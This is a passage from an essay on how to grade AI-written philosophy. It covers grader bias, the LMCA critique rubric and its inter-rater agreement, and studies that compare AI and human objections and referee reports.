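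The objection leaves one valid meaning of "ceiling", the highest score a perfect performer could expect given the noise in the experts' scores. For a correlation, this is the square root of the reliability of the scores the AI judge is compared with, and it rises as the panel grows. Richie and colleagues also accept the weaker claim that low agreement between graders tends to go with low scores for the model. In their first set of simulations, agreement and model scores correlated at 0.48, which may be why so many people took agreement to be a strict limit.

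An AI judge can exceed even a correctly calculated ceiling if it has learned the graders' errors. For example, a researcher might train the judge on the marks of one philosopher who dislikes thought experiments. By the profession's standards, that dislike is an error, and the formula counts it as unpredictable noise. But the AI judge can predict it, and may match this philosopher's marks better than a perfect judge of quality would. This is a practical concern for LMCA, where one person gave most of the scores.

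An AI judge that is more accurate than its human graders is marked wrong whenever it is right and they are wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy measured against pooled human labels, which can still be wrong, can be a lower bound on true accuracy. This is reassuring if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the graders' mistakes. But if a language model and a panel of philosophers are both too easily impressed by polished prose, the model's measured accuracy could be higher than its true accuracy.

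## How can a rubric score rigour rather than agreement with the grader?

Philosophers who disagree about free will may also disagree about how good an essay on it is, even if they read it carefully. If most of a panel holds the same view, averaging their marks won't remove that view's influence. Researchers can address this before grading starts by writing a rubric that graders can apply without relying on their own answer to the philosophical question. There is decent evidence that experts need such a rubric, although most of it comes from outside philosophy.

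### Do experts favour conclusions they already hold?

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short, invented paper to 75 referees from a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. The paper described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Most behaviourists denied that it does. Every referee got the same introduction and methods. In some copies the rewards appeared not to reduce the children's interest, and in others Mahoney swapped two labels on the graph so that they appeared to reduce it.

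The referees rated the methods at 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results suited behaviourism, and at 2.4 when they didn't. Those who saw no results gave the methods 3.4. Because of a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked, the methods section described dividing eight children into threes, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw results that suited behaviourism pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw results that didn't.

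The groups were small, and Mahoney inferred the referees' views from the journal they worked for instead of asking them. The study also had no group of anti-behaviourists to show whether the pattern would reverse. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, describes a 1993 study by Jonathan Koehler that included both sides. Koehler mailed a description of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. The versions differed in whether the methods were good or bad and whether the results supported telepathy. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their own views. This effect seemed stronger among the sceptics, though that difference could easily be chance (p < 0.10).

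Referees may also prefer papers that report an effect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a paper. Those who read the version reporting no difference between treatments found more errors and gave the methods lower scores. This preference can't explain Mahoney's result, because both of his main versions reported a clear effect and differed only in its direction.

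Expertise doesn't seem to stop people's beliefs from influencing their evaluations. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced psychologists' evaluations of invented findings even more than students'. The psychologists were better at spotting weak experiments, but perhaps they applied this skill unevenly. The experiments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* suggest how that happens. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. A grader could do this in good faith, because every fault they found might be real.

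None of those experiments used philosophers. For *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, Tobia recruited 64 people with training in philosophy or theology through a blog on the philosophy of religion. Each read two arguments about a being with "maximal greatness", meaning one that exists necessarily and is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Both arguments assume that anything that is possibly necessary is necessary. One adds that such a being is possible and concludes that it exists, while the other adds that possibly no such being exists and concludes that none does.

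Tobia asked whether each argument was valid, which he explained as whether the conclusion followed from what came before it. Of the theists, 88% called the argument for the being's existence valid, but only 65% said so of its mirror image. Whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether it's true, so belief in God should have made no difference. The atheists and agnostics showed no significant gap, but there were only about ten of each, so the 10-point difference in each group came from one person.

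This is a small sample from one blog, and people may find it unusually hard to be detached about religion. Still, it is direct evidence that trained philosophers can misjudge even the logic of an argument because of its conclusion.

There is also some evidence about politics, but it comes from what philosophers say they would do. Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), in *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy*, surveyed 794 people on a philosophy mailing list, more than a third of them graduate students. About 75% placed themselves on the left and 14% on the right. Among left-leaning respondents, 32% said that a right-leaning perspective would at least occasionally count against a paper they were assessing, and 20% of right-leaning respondents said the same about a left-leaning one.

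These percentages don't measure how much bias would change anyone's marks. Some people who admitted to a bias might correct for it when grading, and others who denied having one might be wrong. The theists in Tobia's experiment presumably didn't think they were letting religion affect their logic.

### The LMCA rubric

Cooper and colleagues wrote the rubric for LMCA, their set of rated critiques, with this problem in mind. Graders give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

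| Item | What the grader scores | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | The position would collapse without them |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | It makes no false claims |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | The meaning is precise |
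| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | All of it is padding |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point | It makes only one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is well made |

**Centrality** depends on how much less likely a position's conclusion would be if the attacked claims were false. Suppose the conclusion follows from either of two independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, so that it has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one claim would lower that to 50%, a third less, so a critique that attacks only that claim has a centrality of about one third. A critique that attacks both would have a centrality of 1.

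**Strength** depends on the reasons a critique gives, so a grader shouldn't reward a confident tone or punish a cautious one. A complaint that could be made about almost any position, such as that it doesn't justify its claims, usually earns nothing. Appeals to authority also earn nothing, so a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets no credit for pointing out that most philosophers disagree with it. This rule is sensible in a field without an answer key, because crediting such appeals would help whichever side was more popular.

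Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but usually not its strength, so a critique that is 90% wrong can still refute a position with the remaining 10%. A string of true but irrelevant remarks can score 1 for correctness without weakening the position at all. Graders have to check logical claims where they can. If they are unsure about a claim, they give it partial credit according to how likely they think it is to be true.

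**Clarity** measures how exact a text's meaning is, not how easy it is to read, so a dense proof can score 1 but a smooth paragraph that could mean three different things can't. **Dead weight** covers empty remarks, such as a complaint about "nuanced complexities" that never names one. A bad argument doesn't count as dead weight, because it is still an attempt to attack the position. **Single issue** describes the critique but doesn't measure its quality.

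Graders calculate the overall score by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjusting for the other qualities. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a confused, padded text might get only 0.5.

The product of centrality and strength does the most to separate the score from the grader's own view of the position. Graders imagine a reader who found the position compelling and estimate how far the critique should lower that reader's confidence. A product of 0.25 means that someone who began fully convinced should end up 75% confident. Graders who reject the position would give the same answer as graders who accept it, if they could imagine this reader equally well. Graders also have to set aside what they already know about the debate, so that a familiar objection gets as much credit as a surprising one.

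If the position is an argument, the product measures how much of the argument's force the critique removes. Suppose an argument for compatibilism would raise an undecided reader's confidence in compatibilism from 50% to 70%. A critique with a product of 0.5 would remove half the increase, leaving the reader at about 60%. A committed compatibilist could give a critique the full score of 1, because refuting one argument for a view doesn't make the view false.

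### Two critiques of Aunt Dahlia

Similar-looking critiques can get very different scores under this rubric. Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion, that is, that you can't get an "ought" from an "is". One position in LMCA tries to do exactly that:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
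3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Two of the critiques begin with the same sentence, to the effect that the conclusion follows but the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". The first then objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because premise 1 is only about what someone believes. You could accept it and still think that Aunt Dahlia is wrong about everything, or that there are no moral truths.

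The other critique objects to premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is itself a moral claim, so the argument has a moral premise after all. Three graders gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00, and gave the first critique 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05.

All three graders gave both critiques 1.00 for centrality, since each attacks a premise the argument needs. Almost all the difference between the critiques came from their scores for strength and correctness. The graders only had to judge whether this argument succeeds in deriving a moral conclusion from facts, not whether any argument could. A philosopher who thinks some other such argument works could therefore give the same scores.

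A rubric can't supply the insight needed to judge rigour. The AI judge Claude Opus 4 went through all seven rubric items in order, accepted that premise 1 contained a hidden moral claim, and gave a mistaken critique 0.9 overall.

Centrality is easy to score in this example, but often isn't. Imagine a critique on which approval voting, where voters can support as many candidates as they like, fails a test every voting system should pass. Suppose approval voting does fail the test, but the test doesn't matter much. If a grader takes the target to be the claim that approval voting passes every important test, the critique is central but weak, perhaps 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. If the grader takes the target to be the claim that it passes this particular test, the critique is strong but not central, and the two scores are reversed. The product is 0.09 either way. Cooper and colleagues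 therefore compare only the products, and don't try to settle disagreements about the separate scores.

### Where graders' views still matter

Some critiques depend on an intuition pump, an imagined case meant to make a claim feel obviously true or false. The critique about money and freedom is one of these. Its scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 overall, from 0.30 to 0.83 for strength, and from 0.34 to 0.95 for correctness. Even to score correctness, graders had to decide whether a certain verdict about its two imaginary people was counterintuitive, as the critique claims.

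For claims like this, the rubric has graders combine their own reaction with a guess about what most people would find intuitive. Cooper and colleagues admit that their own intuitions still influenced the scores, and that such intuitions are often closely tied to a person's overall position. They don't report what the four graders thought about freedom, so it isn't clear whether the grader who gave the low score liked the position. Recording the two parts separately would help. If two graders had opposite reactions but made the same guess about most people, a researcher could see that they disagreed only in their own reactions.

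Graders' background knowledge causes a different problem. One position is that choosing a deaf embryo during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. On this view, choosing the embryo harmed nobody, because the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers have developed serious objections to person-affecting views. A grader who scores the critique's initial appeal will mark it higher than one who takes those objections into account. The graders tried to balance the two, but didn't always agree on how. A grader who rejects person-affecting views will probably remember the objections more easily.

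Graders also have to guess what the position's author already knew. Cooper and colleagues call a point "priced in", and give it little credit, if it would be obvious to anyone who held the position. One position is that every residential district should be made to match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Graders gave it overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, an even wider spread than for the critique about freedom.

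Anyone proposing such a policy has surely heard that people like to choose where they live, but they may not have considered that this could be a right that outweighs equality. The credit the critique deserves for saying so might well depend on how highly the grader values that right. Some philosophers told Peters and colleagues that a paper's politics would affect them on this sort of topic.

The last difficulty arises when a position rests entirely on one contested claim, such as that God exists or that you should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. If the critique attacks that claim, graders can hardly score its strength without taking a side. A critique that merely denies the claim gets a low score because it adds no reasons. This is fair to the position but favours whoever speaks first, since the position may not have offered any reasons either. Cooper and colleagues make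 an exception for "obviously suspect" claims, where a critique can score higher by pointing out the lack of support, but atheists and theists may disagree about which claims those are.

Cooper and colleagues found that differences in bottom-line views caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation. They also report that graders who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed about its strength. This is encouraging, but it's only one critique, and the graders agreed after hours of discussion. They had also worked together on the dataset and may have shared habits of argument that other philosophers lack. Even if bottom-line views distorted the scores of half of all critiques on divisive topics, researchers would still find many critiques whose scores weren't distorted.

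### Other ways to score reasoning

Graders of essays could use more general criteria, such as the philosopher Trudy Govier's three conditions for a good argument. Its premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), be relevant to the conclusion, and together give adequate grounds for it. An argument with irrelevant premises always fails the third condition, but one with acceptable and relevant premises can fail it too. For example, the fact that one philosopher changed her mind about free will is relevant to whether arguments ever change people's minds, but it is poor grounds for saying that they usually do.

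Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used these conditions to test nine language models on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. An AI judge first identified the type of argument behind each model's verdict, such as an argument from analogy or from consequences. Each type has standard critical questions, such as whether the two cases in an analogy really are alike. The judge adapted these questions to the dilemma and put them to the model. Two AI judges then scored the model's answers as failing, partly meeting or fully meeting each of Govier's conditions.

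A utilitarian and a defender of strict moral duties can both do well on this test, because the questions depend on the kind of argument each makes. This is a good way to stop graders from picking whichever objection they like. But graders' views can still affect how they judge acceptability, since a utilitarian and a defender of strict duties will disagree about what is reasonable to believe.

The evidence that the method works is also limited, because no panel of philosophers scored the answers. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed their disagreements. But if each judge had passed 95% of the defences at random, they would have agreed slightly more often, about 90.5% of the time. The two judges were also among the nine models tested.

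Researchers can avoid judging quality almost entirely by testing whether a model can reconstruct somebody else's argument. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on the three main families of moral theory. They gave a model the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. One argument starts from the claim that it can be rational to refuse a machine that would give you a lifetime of pleasure cut off from reality, and concludes that pleasure isn't the only thing worth having for its own sake. A grader who rejects this conclusion can still confirm that a model has recovered it.

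This removes most of the influence of bottom-line views, but it creates other problems. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a measure that rewards finding the right claims without adding wrong ones. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, so listing the wrong number of claims caused much of the original shortfall. A model could also get no credit for splitting a correct conclusion into two correct halves. Some models did as well or better without the source text, presumably because they already knew these famous arguments. A test like this shows whether a model understands an argument, but a philosopher also has to come up with new arguments and notice when they fail.

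Experts could also write a separate checklist for each question. A checklist for essays on free will might include whether the essay explains what it means by "could have done otherwise", and whether it replies to the main objection to its own view. Graders on both sides of the debate could tick such items reliably. But the experts' own views might influence which items they include, so it would be wise to have philosophers from both sides write the list. A checklist would also miss a brilliant argument that nobody had anticipated.

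Researchers could adapt the imagined reader from LMCA to score whole essays. The grader would estimate how much an essay should sway an informed, undecided reader, and could separately score how well the essay deals with objections. Nobody seems to have tested whether philosophers with opposing views would give similar scores.

### Testing whether views leak into scores

Even with a well-worded rubric, graders may still reward agreement, so researchers should check whether graders' views on an essay's conclusion affect their scores. They should ask graders for those views before grading begins, because a good essay might change a grader's mind. It would be better to ask some weeks before, and to mix the relevant questions with others, so that graders don't feel they have just taken a side they have to defend.

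Suppose that compatibilists and their opponents all mark the same essays on free will, and that the average marks come out like this:

| | Essays for compatibilism | Essays against it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders who accept compatibilism | 68 | 60 |
| Graders who reject it | 61 | 65 |

Graders gave essays they agreed with 66.5 on average (the mean of 68 and 65) and essays they disagreed with 60.5 (the mean of 60 and 61), so agreement was worth 6 marks. This figure doesn't depend on whether one side had better essays or harsher graders, because each group of essays and each group of graders counts equally in both averages.

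A researcher who had recruited only compatibilists would have seen a gap of 8 marks and couldn't have known how much of it was due to the quality of the essays. With a one-sided panel, a researcher can measure the effect of graders' views only if the essays are equally good and reach opposite conclusions. Tobia's mirrored arguments come close, but they are five lines long, and nobody can write a full essay against compatibilism that exactly matches one in its favour. Including graders from both sides is therefore more useful than perfect matching. Roughly matched pairs are still worth having, because if one essay were much weaker, every grader might give it a very low mark, which would hide the effect of their views.

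Leakage of agreement into marks can bias a comparison between AI and human essays even if graders have no prejudice against AI. Suppose all the graders hold the same view, and 70% of the AI essays defend it because the model tends towards popular positions, while the human essays are evenly split. If agreement is worth 6 marks, the AI essays gain an average of 1.2 marks over the human essays for their conclusions alone. That is as large as the students' lead over GPT-4 in the Durham study. Researchers can prevent this by telling both the human writers and the AI system which side to argue for.

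A balanced panel also helps, but researchers have to recruit one deliberately. If philosophers were split politically like the respondents to Peters and colleagues' survey, a panel of five chosen at random would have no right-leaning member almost half the time. Even on a balanced panel, the two sides' biases cancel only if they are equally strong. The sceptics in Koehler's study may have been more biased than the parapsychologists, and left-leaning philosophers were more likely than right-leaning ones to admit marking down the other side.

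Graders can give higher marks to essays they agree with without being biased. Some philosophers are compatibilists *because* they find the arguments for compatibilism strong, so we should expect them to give those arguments high marks. To rule out this explanation, researchers need questions that graders should answer the same way whatever their view of the conclusion. One is whether an argument is valid, as in Tobia's experiment. Mahoney's typing error suggests another. Researchers could plant the same flaw, such as a misquoted source or a key word that changes meaning halfway through, in two essays with opposite conclusions and compare how often graders on each side notice it. If compatibilists caught the flaw mainly in essays against compatibilism, their reasons for being compatibilists wouldn't justify the difference.

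### Plausible premises

Some philosophers will object that these rubrics make graders ignore whether the premises are plausible, which they ought to judge. An essay's reasoning can be flawless even when nobody should believe its premises, and it would be odd to call such an essay rigorous. A grader who is sure that the conclusion is false also has evidence against the premises, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise.

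This objection is partly right, and it explains some of Tobia's results better than bias does. He also asked people to rate each argument's strength from 1 to 10. On average, theists rated the argument for God's existence 2.4 points higher than its mirror image, and atheists rated it 1.2 points lower. But given the assumption that both arguments share, their remaining premises can't both be true. If a necessarily existing being is possible, then it exists in every possible situation, so anyone confident that there is no such being has to reject the premise that it is possible. A consistent atheist would therefore find the argument for God's existence weak, and a consistent theist would find its mirror image weak. The same defence doesn't work for the theists' answers about validity.

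Behaviourists could say something similar about the paper Mahoney sent them. If years of evidence suggest that rewards do no harm, a surprising result is some reason to suspect the methods. But behaviourists who welcome the result still have no excuse for overlooking that the paper reports an impossible number of children.

A rubric can best score rigour by letting graders judge plausibility but having them score it separately. They could give one score for whether the conclusion follows, a second for how well the essay supports its premises for a reader who doesn't yet accept them, and a third for how plausible they personally find those premises. Researchers could then compare AI and human essays mainly on the first two scores, and report the third alongside the graders' own views. If AI essays had a large lead only on the third score, the model might just have picked popular premises.

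The second score raises the question of how much support is enough, since every argument rests on some premises it doesn't defend. Graders could estimate what share of specialists would accept a premise without further argument, whether or not they accept it themselves. Researchers could check some of these estimates against surveys. For example, a grader who thought that 60% of philosophers would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem would be overestimating by almost 30 percentage points, according to Bourget and Chalmers' figures. An unpopular premise would need an argument, but should lose marks only if that argument is poor, because penalising unpopularity itself would go back to rewarding conformity.

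## What have experts found when rating AI-written objections and referee reports?

Experts in at least two studies judged many AI-written philosophical objections weak, but neither study compared them fairly with human objections. Scientists have rated AI-written referee reports more favorably, often as highly as human ones or higher. Nobody seems to have published a blind comparison of AI and human referee reports in philosophy.

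### Building LMCA

LMCA seems to be the largest set of expert scores for philosophical objections. The version Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025 has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote 478 of the critiques. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

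The positions cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety, among other subjects. The researchers adapted 168 of the original positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and language models wrote most of the text of 68.

To choose many of the AI-written critiques, they had models write a large number, had their best AI judges score them all, and picked out the ones on which the judges disagreed most. They added some critiques that the best judges had scored highly, including some that didn't deserve their high scores. Then they made the final selection by hand, looking for variety and interest.

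Favoring critiques that the judges disagree about is a sensible way to build a hard test for AI judges, but it rules out a fair comparison between AI and human objections. Suppose a model writes 100 critiques, and the judges agree that 60 are bad and 20 are good. The other 20 are the most likely to enter LMCA, and we could learn little about the full 100 from their average score.

The human critiques aren't a representative sample either, because the researchers wrote some of them and knew especially well what earns a high score on the rubric. Cooper and colleagues say that the AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak. That may reflect the quality of what models wrote in 2025, but it could also result from how the researchers chose the AI-written critiques.

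Scoring a short critique on the rubric's seven items usually took 5 to 15 minutes. When two graders gave very different scores, they discussed the critique, and a grader who had missed something could add a revised rating. Cooper also rechecked the scores on which she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This is a good way to catch slips, but if the same bad argument had fooled both her and the AI judges, nothing would have prompted her to look again.

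### How closely the graders agreed

To find out how far experts agreed, Cooper and colleagues took a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four graders scored all 52, a fifth scored the first 43, and a sixth scored the first 23, all without seeing one another's scores. The graders then discussed the critiques and revised their scores, spending seven or eight hours in two meetings and more time in writing. They were told to change a score only in response to an argument, and never just because others disagreed.

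Here is how the distance measure described earlier works out for the critique about two people without legs, using the two graders who were furthest apart:

| Item | One grader | Other grader | Difference | Weight | Added to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.215 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.106 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
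| Clarity | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.000 |

The total is 0.396, which is a serious disagreement. The other two graders' scores for this critique differed by only 0.002.

For the test set, Cooper and colleagues averaged everyone's final scores and measured how far each grader was from that average, before and after discussion. They did the same for GPT-5, the best model they had tested as a judge:

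| Distance from the final average | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six graders scored |
|---|---|---|
| Graders before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Graders after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Even before discussion, every grader's scores were closer to the final average than GPT-5's were. On the smaller set, though, the furthest grader's scores were almost as far from that average as GPT-5's, and the margins of error were wide.

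The comparison also favours the graders because the average includes their own final scores. With four graders, a grader who never changed a score would be a third further from the average of the other three than from the average of all four. Correcting for this could raise the largest initial distance on the full set from 0.127 to about 0.17, which is no better than GPT-5's.

It is fairer to compare each person's scores with Cooper's first scores, which the others had no part in. On the 209 critiques that she and Caspar Oesterheld both scored, his scores differed from hers by an average of 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other graders, who had each scored between 100 and 130 critiques, differed from her by 0.151 and 0.159, while GPT-5's scores differed by more than 0.2 on the same critiques. So these experts agreed with one another more than with GPT-5, the best model of the time.

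A grader who can't tell good critiques from bad ones can still have small distances, so the researchers also looked at how the graders ordered critiques of the same position. When a grader prefers the worse of two critiques, the penalty is the gap between their final average scores. The graders' initial scores had average penalties between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. The graders evidently made few serious mistakes about which critique was better, but the test set is small for this purpose, and the researchers advise taking these figures "with a large pinch of salt".

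By 2026 they had switched to a correlation, which is easier to compare with results from other fields. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall scores and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85. This ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the experts' scores, which would make that reliability about 0.72.

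That is high for scores from one or two people per critique, since the figure for a single journal referee is typically about 0.34. One reason may be that judging a short objection to a short text is easier than judging a whole paper. The detailed rubric probably helps too. But LMCA also contains many very weak critiques, which raise its figure. Its graders were a small group of collaborators, and philosophers who had never met would probably agree less.

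### What the graders disagreed about

Most of the large initial disagreements arose because graders read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique before counting it as a refutation. In one case, they couldn't agree whether a claim was the main conclusion of a blog post or one of several, even though one of the graders, Oesterheld, had written the post. The answer determined how central a critique of the post's opening assumption was.

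Under the rubric, when a position is ambiguous, graders should mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so a critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings gets a very low score. This stops a critic from scoring well by attacking only the reading that is easiest to refute, but graders still have to agree on which readings are plausible.

Some AI-written critiques were hard to grade because they seemed to make a correct point by accident, then gave an example or explanation that showed no understanding of it. Graders disagreed about how much credit the point deserved. Imperfect blinding could matter here, because AI authorship was often obvious. A grader might assume that a philosopher who wrote a vague but promising sentence had the good version of the argument in mind, but not assume the same of a model.

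Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions that can be refuted only by a longer, more fully explained critique. A vague remark is much easier to mistake for a simple point than for a sophisticated argument.

Graders found it hard to choose exact scores for strength between about 0.2 and 0.8. When their scores in this range differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes couldn't find a reason even after discussing the difference. Discussion usually did reveal a reason for differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.10.

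The meetings settled most of the large disagreements, but three remained. Two were over critiques described earlier, the one about two people without legs and the one about ethnic quotas for housing. In the third, the graders still found each other's readings of the text implausible.

### Counterexamples by Claude

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. The philosophers called GPT-4-era models "bland" and "cowardly", and complained that they were too neutral and passive to be useful critics. The interviews did not involve blind grading.

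Drucker and Mahowald (2026) later tested whether a model's objections work. In *The Counterexample Game*, they used a traditional philosophical exercise in which one person defines a concept and another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." Claude Opus 4.5 produced a counterexample, a separate copy of the model repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated.

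Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples from early in the process. On average, they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus accepted 60% of the same set.

The five people gave 300 verdicts in all, and they disagreed with Opus mostly about counterexamples it had accepted. They rejected those in 96 of 180 verdicts (53%). When Opus had rejected a counterexample, they agreed with it in 108 of 120 verdicts (90%).

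Some of the counterexamples were good. Everyone accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player who is playing a game without having any fun. Everyone, including Opus, rejected one meant to show that neighbours needn't live close together. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, but two miles can count as close in the countryside. Opus thought that children's make-believe was a game without fixed rules, and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people denied that it was a game at all.

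The graders often disagreed with one another too. Kappa for the ten pairs of graders ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 and averaged about 0.27. Under one definition, to accuse someone is to say that they did something wrong. The counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three graders thought this refuted the definition, one thought the remark was an accusation that the definition already covered, and one thought the definition was ambiguous.

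We don't know whether philosophers would do better than Opus's 32%, because nobody asked any to produce counterexamples. The graders also knew that a model had written all the counterexamples. The task gets harder as the definitions improve, and Opus, a generous grader, judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid but no more than 30% from the sixth onwards. A person might run out of good objections just as fast. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5.

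Cooper and colleagues describe a way to test newer models without asking experts to score everything again. One model writes a new critique of a position in LMCA. A second model then scores it after seeing the rubric and the experts' scores for existing critiques of the same position. They say this gives fairly accurate scores, but so far their published index measures only how well models judge critiques, not how well they write them.

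### Referee reports in the sciences

Daily Nous describes a suspected case of AI-written refereeing, which suggests that AI-written referee reports are already circulating in philosophy. The case doesn't tell us how good such reports are, so evidence of their quality has to come from other fields.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed comparison in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the official referee reports on 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, had three AI systems review the same early versions, and split all the reports into separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of these criticisms, all on papers in their own areas. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the referee had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best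 and worst human referee for each paper.

| Referee | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, got the top score for significance and came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed more often than the best human referee's, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The same scientists had chosen the best referee after reading the reports, which should have favoured that person and makes the result more impressive. The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant.

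The AI reports contained at most five criticisms each, while the human ones averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues treat this limit as a handicap for AI, but it could equally help, since a referee limited to five points will leave out the weakest. The best human referees also gave authors more good criticisms in total. Across all the ratings, 544 of their criticisms passed every test, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's.

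When the scientists judged whole reports instead, they rated GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human referee on 48.6% of papers and at least as good as the worst on 73.4%. These judgements were probably not blind, because the AI criticisms followed a fixed layout of claims, quotations and comments, and the scientists had to say which AI systems were as good as the human referees.

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. Kappa was only 0.28 because they judged most criticisms correct. Gwet's statistic, which Kim and colleagues prefer, was 0.82. The low kappa means the scientists mostly disagreed about which criticisms were wrong.

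In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) did more to hide which reports were written by AI. They compared 77 human and 41 AI reports on 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two investigators rewrote all the reports in a single template, removing bullet points, headings and phrases typical of language models. Two experienced editors then scored them blind on seven qualities, such as focus, balance and precision, for a total out of 14. The AI reports averaged 13.2 and the human ones 11.4. The AI reports also varied much less, so part of the gap is probably due to some human referees writing careless reports.

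This is good evidence that editors like AI reports even when they don't know the source, but weaker evidence that the criticisms in them were right. Accuracy was only part of precision, one of the seven qualities, and a report with no points for precision could still score 12, more than the human average. The investigators who rewrote the reports knew which ones were by AI, and could have improved some without meaning to. The study also didn't measure how much the two editors agreed.

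Zancanaro and colleagues also compared the AI and human recommendations with the journal's decisions. The AI recommendation matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts, and the human referees' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 manuscripts with a clear majority. This is a good result for the AI, since the editors presumably had the human reports when they decided.

Other AI systems have been far too lenient. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, human referees recommended rejecting 73% of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting only 2%. Those recommendations would have told an editor almost nothing about which papers to reject, however helpful the comments were.

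Early results from medical journals in the BMJ group also favour AI, but they are very limited. For *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had one editor score 25 AI reports and 10 human ones on five submissions. The AI reports scored 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reports. A second editor has yet to score them, and the full study will cover 200 submissions.

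### What authors and referees thought
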